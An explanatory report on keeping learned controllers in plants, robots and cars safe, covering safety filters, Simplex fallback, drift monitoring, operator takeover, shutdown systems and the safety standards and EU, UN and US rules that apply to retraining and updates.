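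The filter does nearly the same calculation as MPC, except that its objective is to stay close to the learned controller's command. It also depends on the model in the same way. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) warn in *Predictive control barrier functions* that minor deviations from the model can make the filter fail. They add a second optimisation that always has a solution and steers the plant back to where the filter works.

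Shielding does the planning before the plant starts. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) treats safety as a game between the controller and its environment. The designer describes the plant with a finite number of states and marks some as forbidden. An algorithm then also rules out every state from which the environment could force the plant into a forbidden one, whatever the controller did. The result is a table of the commands permitted in each remaining state. For the tank with the slow valve and whole-number commands, the table would permit a command of 3 units at 1.2 m, but not one of 4 units.

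The shield can give the agent a list of permitted commands to choose from, or let it choose freely and replace any forbidden command. It can also enforce timing rules, such as keeping a valve open for at least three seconds once it opens. The model used to build the table can be coarse, but it has to include everything the real plant might do. A table built for 0.1 m per unit would fail with the stronger pump too.

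### Filters on real machines

Robot arms provide one of the clearest comparisons of learned controllers with and without a filter. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks on human demonstrations of three tasks: sorting blocks beside a person, taking blocks from a moving hand, and putting a fork into a mouth. The measured feeding trials used a printed face. They counted the arm as unsafe whenever it could have hit the person harder than the task allowed, even if it touched nobody.

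| Task | Unsafe time, no filter | Unsafe time, filter | Task success, no filter | Task success, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 67% | 0% | 77% | 80% |
| Handover, first network | 32% | 0% | 100% | 97% |
| Handover, second network | 41% | 0% | 77% | 80% |
| Feeding | 85% | 0% | 63% | 63% |

The filter barely reduced the success rate because it only slows the arm down along the network's planned path. When Römer and colleagues used a barrier filter for the sorting task instead, success fell to 43%. That filter pushed the arm aside to avoid the person, often into positions that were missing from the demonstrations, and the network had trouble recovering. A filter can therefore cause distribution shift itself. The comparison favors a filter that Römer and colleagues developed themselves, but their explanation is plausible, and it would apply to any controller trained without the filter.

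In *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (2026), Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues tested a filter on a full-size electric car near the limit of its tyres' grip. A neural network estimates how much margin the car would keep with the best possible driving, and the filter limits how fast this margin may shrink, much as in the tank. A professional driver was told to leave a marked corridor, but the car's centre of gravity stayed inside the corridor in every session, with accelerations of up to about 1 g. The filter changed 84.1% of the driver's commands, and close to the boundary it often steered in the opposite direction to the driver.

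The real car was never driven without the filter, so it is unknown how much the filter slowed it. The reported 3.1% difference in lap times is between three versions of the filter. In simulation, a deliberately aggressive controller left the corridor in every trial without the filter and in none with it, as long as the filter used the right friction coefficient. When the true coefficient was 0.92, an error of 0.20 in either direction made the car leave the corridor in 40–43% of trials, and an error of 0.30 did so in about 90%. Assuming too little grip was also dangerous, because the resulting corrections could push the car out of the corridor. On the real car, the assumed values ranged only from 0.80 to 1.00, where the simulations had predicted few problems.

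Other hardware results are less encouraging. In *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2026), a robot arm carrying 6.8 kg had to avoid an obstacle. It stayed safe in 30% of runs with plain MPC and in only 40% with a safety filter. Building the safety calculation into the MPC problem raised the figure to 80%.

A filter can also keep a machine safe but prevent it from finishing its job. In *Safe Quadrotor Navigation using Composite Control Barrier Functions* (2025), a small drone was commanded to fly forward at 1 m/s through a cluttered hallway. The filter steered it around and over the obstacles until it reached a dead end, where it hovered. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses the unwanted resting points and endless loops that such filters can create.

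Filters are especially useful for a controller that learns while in use, because they let it explore safely. In *Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning*, Ruddick, Ceusters and colleagues (2024) trained an RL agent on a real home-energy system behind a safety layer. The training was safe, but the agent's final costs only matched those of simple rules.

### Switching to a simpler controller

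Filters often need their own fallback. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) describes a power-system example in which a filter replaced each forbidden command with the nearest permitted one, but the voltage still went outside its limits by up to about 1% of the nominal value. Such a filter gives no hard guarantee unless a fallback can take over.

The Simplex architecture can replace the learned controller completely. It combines a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, a simple controller that engineers trust, and a monitor that switches between them. The monitor has to switch while the simple controller can still recover, so engineers first work out an invariant set for the simple controller, which is a set of states that the plant never leaves while that controller runs it. They then shrink this set by the furthest the plant could move before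 the switch takes effect, as *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) explains.

Suppose the tank's monitor checks the level once a minute and the simple controller can close the valve at once. At the maximum inflow of 4 units, the level should rise by at most 0.4 m between checks, so the monitor must switch to the simple controller at 2.0 m to prevent an overflow at 2.4 m. With the stronger pump, the level could rise by 1.0 m in that minute, and switching at 2.0 m might be too late. Both the filter and the switch would then have failed because of the wrong pump model.

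Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built such a system for a rotating arm that balances a pole. A neural network normally does the balancing, with a simple linear controller as backup. The monitor calculates an instability index from the angles and speeds of the arm and pole:

$$I = x^\top P x.$$

The matrix $P$ is chosen so that the backup can recover from any state with $I<1$. The monitor switches to the backup when $I$ reaches 1 and returns control to the network only when $I$ falls below 0.1. Without this gap, control could keep switching back and forth between the two. In one test, a push to the pole led the network towards instability, but the backup brought the pole upright and the network resumed control.

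The monitor also takes over if the network's command arrives late, which is a realistic risk. The network ran under Linux, and its slowest recorded response took 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available.

A monitor's worst error is to classify an unrecoverable state as safe. Nesti and colleagues looked for such errors by running simulations from the edge of the safe region with the model's parameters varied by 5%. They found none, but acknowledge that sampling cannot rule them out. A strict guarantee would also require the monitor to predict the next state, since one bad command could carry the pole past the point of recovery. They omitted this prediction because computing time was limited and no command had done this in their experiments.

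In the traditional Simplex design, once the simple controller takes over, it stays in charge. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) adds a rule for returning control to the learned controller and retrains the network on the situations that caused the switch. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) blends the two controllers' outputs to smooth the sudden jump in commands at a switch.

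The DeepMind and Trane cooling trial had a similar fallback. When the learned controller could not find a safe action, it returned control to Trane's existing rules, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). This kind of backup is attractive in an old plant because the previous controller has already run for years.

### How engineers notice a failure

A drift monitor compares the plant's measured behaviour with the model's prediction. With the stronger pump, the first unit of inflow into an empty tank would raise the level by 25 cm instead of 10 cm, so a monitor could raise an alarm long before the level came near 2.0 m. In the simulations of *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the model's prediction error was also the main predictor of how well a filter worked.

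Small drifts are harder to separate from noise. Suppose the predicted rise normally has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 cm, and wear then adds a constant 2 cm a minute. A monitor that runs around the clock and raises an alarm when the error reaches 3 cm detects the change after about 6 minutes on average, but also gives about two false alarms a day. Raising the threshold to 4 cm reduces false alarms to one every three weeks, but detection takes about 44 minutes.

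Adding up the errors $r_k$ over time works better:

$$S_k = \max(0,\; S_{k-1} + r_k - 1\text{ cm}).$$

In normal operation, the subtraction keeps pulling $S$ back towards zero. After the change, $S$ grows by about 1 cm a minute. An alarm set at $S=5$ cm still comes after about 6 minutes, with a false alarm only every two or three months. These figures assume that the errors in successive minutes are independent. But real errors often persist, as when a cold spell affects every prediction for a week, and this makes false alarms more frequent.

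An out-of-distribution alarm estimates whether the controller's inputs resemble the data the controller was trained on. Suppose one decision in 10,000 involves an unfamiliar situation, and the alarm detects 95% of these but also flags 1% of familiar ones. In 10,000 decisions, it will give about 100 false alarms and one real one. At one decision a minute, that is about 14 false alarms a day, and staff will soon stop paying attention. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%.

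Even a perfect out-of-distribution alarm would miss some failures. The reactor's worn pump, for example, at first left the temperatures looking like those in the training data, though a drift monitor could detect the change. Fog can do the reverse, changing a car's camera images while the car still responds normally to steering.

Engineers can also count how often a filter intervenes. A rising count may mean that the controller has got worse or that the plant is operating closer to its limit. In *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026), a person operated a robot through a filter that kept it from touching the wrong switch. The filter changed 8.45% of commands in one arrangement of the switches and 26.78% in another. The robot spent different amounts of time near the filter's boundary in the two arrangements, so the percentages don't show which task was harder. On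 Sahin and colleagues' car, the intervention rate differed by 23 percentage points between two consecutive drives with the same settings.

A low number of interventions isn't necessarily a sign of safety either. In the car simulations, the filter intervened in 92% of steps when it assumed the least grip and in 60% when it assumed the most, but assuming too much grip made the car leave the corridor. A filter with an over-optimistic model intervenes less because it predicts less danger.

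A very high count may mean that the backup is choosing most of the actions. In the simulations of *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026), learned policies for several machines broke constraints in 0.6–7.0% of episodes without a filter and in none with one. But the filter also applied a strict test of predicted cost, and at first it accepted only 4.4% of the learned proposals for a robot arm. A more tolerant test raised this to 97.1% and still met the conditions for the stability proof.

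### When an operator has to take over

Operators can recognise problems that no designer anticipated, but they need time. If the tank's level reaches the alarm at 2.1 m with the valve fully open, the operator has 45 seconds before the tank overflows, or 18 seconds with the stronger pump. The X-15 broke up 17 seconds after its adaptive controller began to oscillate. Operators have much more time with a distillation column. At Yokkaichi, they used to adjust the column's valves only about every 15 minutes.

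One fault can set off many alarms, and each one takes some of the operator's attention. In the last 11 minutes before the 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, two operators received 275 alarms, according to Britain's Health and Safety Executive. At 25 alarms a minute, nobody could have read them all, let alone worked out which ones mattered. Adding a drift monitor and an out-of-distribution alarm to every learned controller could make this worse.

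Operators also need practice. Before the plant had the learned controller, the staff at Yokkaichi made about 35,000 rounds of valve adjustments a year. After more than four years of automatic control, newer operators may have made hardly any, yet they would have to take over in conditions too difficult for the controller.

Handing control back to people can fail when they lack practice at manual control. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and its autopilot disconnected. The crew stalled the aircraft, and it hit the Atlantic less than five minutes later. French investigators noted that the co-pilots had received no training in flying by hand at high altitude. A plant can reduce this risk by scheduling regular manual shifts or simulator sessions, although manual shifts give up some of the savings that justified the controller.

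People may also intervene when they shouldn't, as Yokkaichi's nervous operators nearly did, or fail to intervene because they trust the system too much, as in the BlueCruise crashes. Human takeover therefore protects best against slow failures in plants whose operators still practise manual control, and least against sudden failures.

### An independent shutdown system

An independent shutdown system has its own sensor, logic, and valve or switch. It usually applies a fixed rule, such as closing the tank's second valve when the float reaches 2.2 m. The learned controller cannot change this rule or override the valve. The interlocks that stayed active at Yokkaichi have this role.

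Some engineers conclude that the learned controller's correctness doesn't affect safety. No command can make the tank overflow as long as the shutdown system works, and a float switch is much easier to test than a neural network. The usual reply is that a bad controller triggers the shutdown system more often, and each time there is a small chance that the shutdown system will fail.

A numerical example illustrates both arguments. A vessel shuts down at 10 bar, and its pressure varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.2 bar, independently from minute to minute. The existing controller holds the average at 9.0 bar, five standard deviations below the limit, so the pressure reaches 10 bar about once every seven years. A learned controller rewarded for higher output holds the average at 9.2 bar with the same variation, and the vessel shuts down about 17 times a year.

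Suppose also that the shutdown system develops a hidden fault, such as a stuck valve, once every 500 years on average. Engineers test the system every year, so a fault stays hidden for six months on average, and the system is out of order 0.1% of the time. An accident happens if the pressure reaches 10 bar while a fault is hidden. With the existing controller, this happens about once every 6,600 years. With the learned one, the pressure reaches 10 bar during nearly every hidden fault, so an accident happens about once every 530 years.

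The learned controller has therefore made accidents about 12 times as frequent, even though the shutdown system is the same. But however badly it behaved, it could never make them more frequent than once every 500 years, because each accident requires a new fault in the shutdown system. The shutdown system limits the risk from a bad controller, but the controller's quality still matters. Frequent trips also reduce production and tempt staff to raise the trip point or bypass the system, which would remove the limit.

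That limit also assumes that the shutdown system is fast enough. Suppose the tank's second valve takes 15 seconds to stop the flow. At the inflow its designers expected, the level rises from 2.2 to 2.3 m in that time. With the stronger pump, it rises to 2.45 m and the tank overflows, even though every part of the shutdown system worked. Separate hardware doesn't prevent this if its designers relied on the same wrong inflow figure as the designers of the filter. Anyone who replaces the pump has to check every layer again.

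A shutdown system protects only against the dangers its sensors measure. If it measures only pressure, it will not trip when a controller slowly wears out a pump or makes a poor product within the pressure limit. It also needs a safe state to put the machine in. A tank can be left for hours with its valve closed, but a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway may cause a crash, and an aircraft cannot stop in flight. In such machines, another controller has to keep working after the learned one fails.

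## What do safety standards and laws require?

In the pressure-vessel example, the learned controller raised the accident rate from one every 6,600 years to one every 530 years. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on control and protection systems working correctly. Engineers use its standards to decide whether such a rate is acceptable and what evidence they need, but most of these standards assume that people write a machine's software line by line. Laws determine who checks the evidence and whether someone must check it again each time engineers retrain a controller or update a car.

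### From a hazard to an integrity level

Engineers first identify a hazard, estimate how often it would cause an accident without protection, and decide how often they can tolerate one. Suppose the vessel's owner tolerates one accident in 5,000 years. With the existing controller, the pressure reaches 10 bar about once every seven years, so the shutdown system may fail on at most

$$\frac{7}{5000} = 0.0014$$

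of those occasions. IEC 61508, the general international standard for functional safety, sorts such targets into four safety integrity levels (SILs).

| Level | Chance of failure when needed, below | Dangerous failures per hour, below |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | $10^{-5}$ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | $10^{-6}$ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | $10^{-7}$ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | $10^{-8}$ |

The target of 0.0014 is in the SIL 2 range. The vessel's shutdown system is out of order 0.1% of the time, so it meets the target.

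The last column is for protection that a plant needs more than once a year. With the learned controller, the pressure reaches 10 bar about 17 times a year, so nearly every hidden fault in the shutdown system leads to an accident. Faults must therefore occur less than once every 5,000 years, or $2.3\times10^{-8}$ per hour, which requires SIL 3. The existing system develops a fault every 500 years, ten times too often. The owner would need a better shutdown system or a lower average pressure, even though the shutdown system has not changed.

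Engineers can estimate hardware failure rates from records of similar parts. Software fails because somebody made a mistake in it, and testing alone can't show that such mistakes are rare enough. Showing fewer than $10^{-7}$ dangerous failures per hour would take 30 million hours of testing without one, or about 3,400 years, by the rule of three. IEC 61508 therefore sets requirements for how engineers develop the software. A higher SIL requires more rigorous specification, reviews and tests. Engineers must also be able to trace each safety requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it.

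### Why a neural network fits badly

A conventional program might contain the line "if the pressure exceeds 10 bar, close the valve". A reviewer can find that line, compare it with the requirement and write a test for it. A small neural network that does the same job might perform 2,750 multiplications, none of which corresponds to the requirement. Its engineers specified the behaviour indirectly, through training data and a cost function.

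Common measures of test quality are also much less useful for neural networks. Testers of conventional software measure the share of a program's lines or branches that their tests have run. A neural network's program is usually a short loop that multiplies and adds, whatever the input, so one test may run nearly every line. Full coverage is therefore almost no evidence of how the network behaves on other inputs.

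Changes to a learned controller are also harder to assess. When a programmer edits ten lines of conventional code, engineers can work out which functions depend on them and repeat only the relevant tests. Retraining may change every weight in a network, so they have to repeat all the tests. Formal proofs could replace some of this testing, but so far only for small networks controlling well-modelled plants.

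### What the standards contain

The table covers the main standards for plants and cars. Committees were preparing new editions of IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 in 2025.

| Document | Edition | Learned components | Changes in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, general | 2010 | No general method; advises against AI for correcting faults at SIL 2 and above | Impact analysis before any change to safety software |
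| IEC 61511, process plants | 2016, amended 2017 | No specific method | Impact analysis before any change to the shutdown system |
| ISO 26262, cars | 2018 | No specific method | Impact analysis before a change |
| ISO 21448, cars | 2022 | Covers limits of sensors and algorithms, with some guidance on machine learning | Monitoring of cars on the road |
| ISO/PAS 8800, AI in road vehicles | 2024 | Covers data, training, testing and the safety argument | Monitoring, and renewed evaluation after retraining |
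| ISO/IEC TR 5469, AI and functional safety | 2024 | Classifies techniques and uses, without setting requirements | Discusses drift, reward errors and unsafe exploration |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440, its planned successor | In draft in 2025 | Intended to set requirements | Not final |

None of the established standards forbids learned software outright. IEC 61511 lets plants avoid most of the difficulty of using it by separating ordinary control from the shutdown system. A learned controller on the ordinary side needs no safety integrity level (SIL), but the hazard analysis may not assume that it causes a dangerous situation less often than once in $10^5$ hours, or about 11 years, however well it has performed. The same limit applies to any ordinary control system. This separation helps explain how a plant such as Yokkaichi can run an RL controller without a formal proof.

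ISO 26262 uses automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), from A to D. Engineers rate how severe the injuries could be (S1 to S3), how often the situation arises (E1 to E4) and how hard it would be for the driver to stay in control (C1 to C3). The level is ASIL A if the three numbers add up to 7 and ASIL D if they add up to 10. Ordinary quality management is enough if the sum is below 7.

Suppose BMW's torque agent could suddenly send all the torque to the rear motor on a wet bend. If engineers rated this hazard S3, E3 and C2, the ratings would add up to 8, which corresponds to ASIL B. They would have trouble producing the evidence ASIL B requires for the neural network. They could instead add a simple limiter on how fast the torque split can change, develop the limiter to ASIL B, and leave the agent under ordinary quality management. They would also have to show that the agent can't corrupt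 the limiter's memory or delay its calculations.

A simple limiter can't safeguard a network that has to recognise a lorry, because it can't check whether the lorry is there. ISO 26262 mainly deals with faults, and a camera blinded by glare may not have one. ISO 21448 fills this gap by requiring manufacturers to test fault-free systems in conditions known to make them behave dangerously, and to search for unknown ones. ISO/PAS 8800 adds detail for AI, such as how engineers should specify and check a training set. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can publish faster than a full standard but must later convert into one or withdraw.

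ISO/IEC TR 5469 helps classify industrial controllers. One of its categories covers AI that has no safety function but can affect one indirectly, for instance by making a shutdown system act more often. The vessel's learned controller belongs in this category. An owner who classified it as irrelevant to safety because it has no safety function would miss the twelvefold increase in accidents.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

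Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), is a law and applies from 20 January 2027. It covers machines with powered moving parts but excludes motor vehicles covered by the EU's vehicle-approval law. In a chemical plant, it is more relevant to pumps, compressors and robots than to distillation columns, which have no moving parts of their own.

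Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, but the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories that require assessment by a notified body, an outside organisation authorised by a member state. Two of these categories concern machine learning: safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", and machines with such systems built in.

The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether a frozen neural network counts. Cristal Standards (2025) argues that it does, because it evolved during training. This interpretation is unofficial and fits the wording poorly. The regulation requires manufacturers to assess hazards that might arise from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour during its life, which makes little sense for a network that never changes. But the criteria for compulsory outside assessment include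 missing standards and uncertain methods of risk assessment, and both can apply to frozen networks. A manufacturer who assumes that frozen networks don't count takes a legal risk.

Some products may need assessment by a notified body whether or not their neural network is frozen. A device that detects people near a machine is in a second list, where the manufacturer may assess its own product only if it follows harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. These are European standards that give a product the legal presumption that it complies. If no such standard covers a neural network that detects people, the manufacturer needs a notified body. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards until harmonised ones appear, and to take account of the state of science and technology.

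The European Union allows machines to keep learning in service, but manufacturers must set the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings in ways that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. A controller that may adjust its gain only within a range engineers have already proved safe would fit this rule well. The machine must also identify the software it needs to operate safely and record any changes to it.

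### The AI Act after the 2026 Omnibus

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets extra requirements for "high-risk" systems, including risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. AI safety components in machinery could originally have faced both these requirements and those of the Machinery Regulation, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal May 2026* (2026) reports that Germany and companies including Siemens and ASML lobbied against this overlap.

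The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), largely removed the overlap by moving machinery to the part of the AI Act under which only a few of the act's articles apply directly. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* concludes that, in principle, a manufacturer won't need a separate assessment under the AI Act. The European Commission must write requirements equivalent to the AI Act's high-risk duties into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Manufacturers may therefore have to follow the Machinery Regulation without those additions for up to 18 months after January 2027.

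Road vehicles were already in that part of the AI Act. The Commission must take the act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules, but those requirements don't apply directly to a carmaker's driving software.

The European Union also changed the definition of a safety component, which determines whether an energy-saving controller counts as one. The law's introduction excludes AI intended solely for purposes such as performance optimisation or automation, a description that fits the controllers at Yokkaichi and Fadhili. But the definition itself also covers any component whose failure "endangers the health and safety of persons or property". An owner would have to argue that the interlocks keep a controller failure from endangering anyone. This isn't always true, since the shutdown system in the vessel example is sometimes out of order.

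The AI Act's high-risk duties will apply directly to some plants from 2 December 2027. They cover AI safety components in critical infrastructure, such as gas, water, heating and electricity supply. ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* gives traffic-management infrastructure as another example.

### UN rules for vehicles

The EU, Japan, Britain and many other countries base their vehicle rules on United Nations regulations. An approval authority must approve each type of vehicle before sale, usually after a technical service has tested it. Three of the regulations are especially relevant to learned software:

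- UN Regulation 156 covers software updates. The manufacturer needs a certified system for managing them, which an authority has to renew every three years. For each update, the manufacturer must work out which cars it affects and whether it changes anything an authority has approved.
- UN Regulation 171 covers supervised (Level 2) driver assistance. The car must check that the driver is paying attention, and the manufacturer must monitor the system in service and report to the authority.
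- UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, during which the driver may stop watching the road but must be ready to take over.

A broader regulation on automated driving was due for a vote in June 2026. Its draft combined tests, a documented safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, and monitoring on the road. This combination is sensible because track tests or road miles alone reveal little about rare events.

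Regulation 156 would be hard to apply to a car that learns while it drives, although it does not forbid this. The regulation uses identification numbers to link a car's software to its approval, and these would be of little use if every car's network kept changing.

### American practice

In the United States, no authority approves a new car model's safety before it goes on sale, although the Environmental Protection Agency must certify its emissions. Manufacturers themselves certify that their cars meet federal safety standards, and none of these standards tests how well an automated system drives. Once a car is on sale, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate it and seek a recall, as it has with Tesla and Waymo. Some states also require permits for driverless cars.

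The Occupational Safety and Health Administration requires chemical plants with large quantities of certain hazardous substances to assess the effect on safety, inform the affected staff and train them before changing technology, equipment or procedures. The rules exempt a "replacement in kind", meaning one that meets the existing design specification. An owner could argue that a controller's retrained weights qualify if the specification lists the permitted commands and operating range. This argument is weak if the new weights push the process closer to its limits.

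The most specific official advice on AI in plants is not binding. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with the FBI, the NSA and agencies from six other countries, covers AI in the computers that run physical equipment. It advises owners to consider first whether an established technology would do the job. It then advises them to test an AI system away from the plant, with real control hardware where possible, and to set thresholds at which control returns to a non-AI system.

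The agencies advise owners to limit how much AI actively controls equipment without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice. This would be difficult to follow literally for a cooling controller that makes 288 decisions a day. But CISA also suggests using safety thresholds or other sensors to trigger human intervention. A controller that runs alone in normal conditions and alerts an operator near a limit would fit this advice, though the operator would still need enough time to respond.

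The guidance is stricter about language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". It also recommends sending data out of the plant's network without giving the AI permanent access to that network. This suits a system that advises operators, but a cloud-based controller would need a route back into the plant to send commands, so the recommendation favours running the controller on site.

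CISA acknowledges that current AI standards mostly concern office and business computing, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards for critical infrastructure.

### A plant controller retrained every month

Suppose a learned controller runs a pressure vessel that has an independent shutdown system, and engineers retrain the controller each month on new data. Several people may have to reassess the controller, depending on what changed.

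| Change | What needs reassessment | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| New weights, same permitted commands and operating range | The controller's behaviour in simulation and in a supervised trial | The owner's engineers, with the supplier |
| New weights that bring the vessel closer to 10 bar | The hazard analysis and the shutdown system's SIL | The owner's process-safety team |
| New weights in a network that is itself part of the shutdown system | The whole safety function | Safety assessors independent of the design team |
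| New weights in a machine's self-evolving safety component | Compliance with the Machinery Regulation | The manufacturer, under a notified body's supervision |

The owner's engineers can't tell the first two changes apart by waiting for shutdowns. They would need 21 years without the pressure reaching 10 bar to show, with 95% confidence, that it does so no more than once every seven years. But if they record the pressure once a minute, they get 43,200 readings in a month. In the earlier example, the readings were independent and had a standard deviation of 0.2 bar, so a month of them would give the average to within about 0.002 bar. A rise from 9.0 to 9.2 bar would be obvious within the first hour. Real readings are less independent, and rare large deviations matter more than the average, so the engineers should also check the highest readings.

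In Europe, owners of sites with large quantities of dangerous substances must review their safety documents when a change could significantly affect the risk of a major accident. Neither European nor American law normally requires an authority to approve each new set of weights for an ordinary controller. The owner remains responsible even if the supplier retrained the controller.

European Union law treats anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine as its manufacturer, with the same duty to assess it, except for private people who modify a machine for their own use. Retraining counts only if the original manufacturer did not plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and the machine then needs certain further protective measures, such as a guard that requires changes to the safety control system. An owner who retrains a robot within the manufacturer's plan therefore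 doesn't become its manufacturer. But the definition could miss unplanned retraining that makes a robot more dangerous, if the remedy is to restrict its software rather than add one of these measures.

For safety components, the type of approval affects how much work each new version takes. If a notified body has examined one specific version, the manufacturer has to report any change that may affect compliance, and the change may need additional approval. Under full quality assurance, the notified body approves and audits the manufacturer's procedures for designing and testing the product. This is more practical for monthly retraining, but the manufacturer's tests have to catch any bad version because the notified body doesn't examine each one.

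### A car updated over the air

Suppose a carmaker sends out two updates, one with a new torque-splitting network and one with a new driving network. In a country that applies the UN rules, the carmaker first has to determine whether each update affects an approved function.

The torque update changes the car's energy use, which is part of its approval, so even a 2% saving may require the carmaker to contact the authority. The engineers would also check that the new network can't override the limiter or make the car less stable on a bend.

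The driving update clearly affects approved functions if it changes how the car steers or warns the driver. The approval authority decides whether it can extend the existing approval and whether a technical service has to repeat any tests. The carmaker must also make sure that a failed download can't leave the car in an unsafe state.

In the United States, the carmaker could send out both updates without safety approval from NHTSA, so updates reach the road sooner, whether they are good or bad. The carmaker would still have to make sure the car met federal standards and notify the agency if an update repaired a safety defect.

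### Does re-approval block improvement?

Manufacturers object that re-approval delays updates that would make machines safer. For example, if a fleet has 100 injury crashes a year and an update would prevent 20% of them, delaying it three months for review would result in five more crashes.

Review also stops some bad updates. Suppose one would double the crash rate, and the carmaker would take three months to notice and withdraw it. Blocking it would prevent 25 crashes. If every update were as good or as bad as these two, and reviewers caught every bad one, a three-month review would reduce crashes overall only if more than one update in six was bad. That seems a high proportion for a competent carmaker. Delaying a good update by two weeks would lead to only about 0.8 extra crashes, so a two-week review would reduce crashes overall if more than about one update in 34 was bad. The objection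 is persuasive against slow reviews of every update, but much less so against quick reviews that focus on risky changes.

Regulators partly accept that a system can change after approval without being assessed again. Under UN Regulation 156, an authority certifies the carmaker's update process, so it doesn't have to examine updates that don't affect approved functions. The Machinery Regulation doesn't count planned changes as substantial modifications. Under the AI Act, changes to a high-risk system that keeps learning don't require a new assessment if the provider determined them in advance and documented them in the first assessment.

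Engineers find it hard to plan changes to a neural network because they rarely know a safe range for its weights. They can plan the tests each new version must pass, but whether passing them is enough remains a matter of judgement.

The AI Act can also discourage improvements to existing systems. It generally exempts high-risk systems already in use when its duties begin, until their design changes significantly. The owner of a heating network could therefore keep an old learned safety component unchanged to avoid the cost of compliance, even if a newer version would be safer. The Act does not specify whether retraining the component on new data counts as a significant change.
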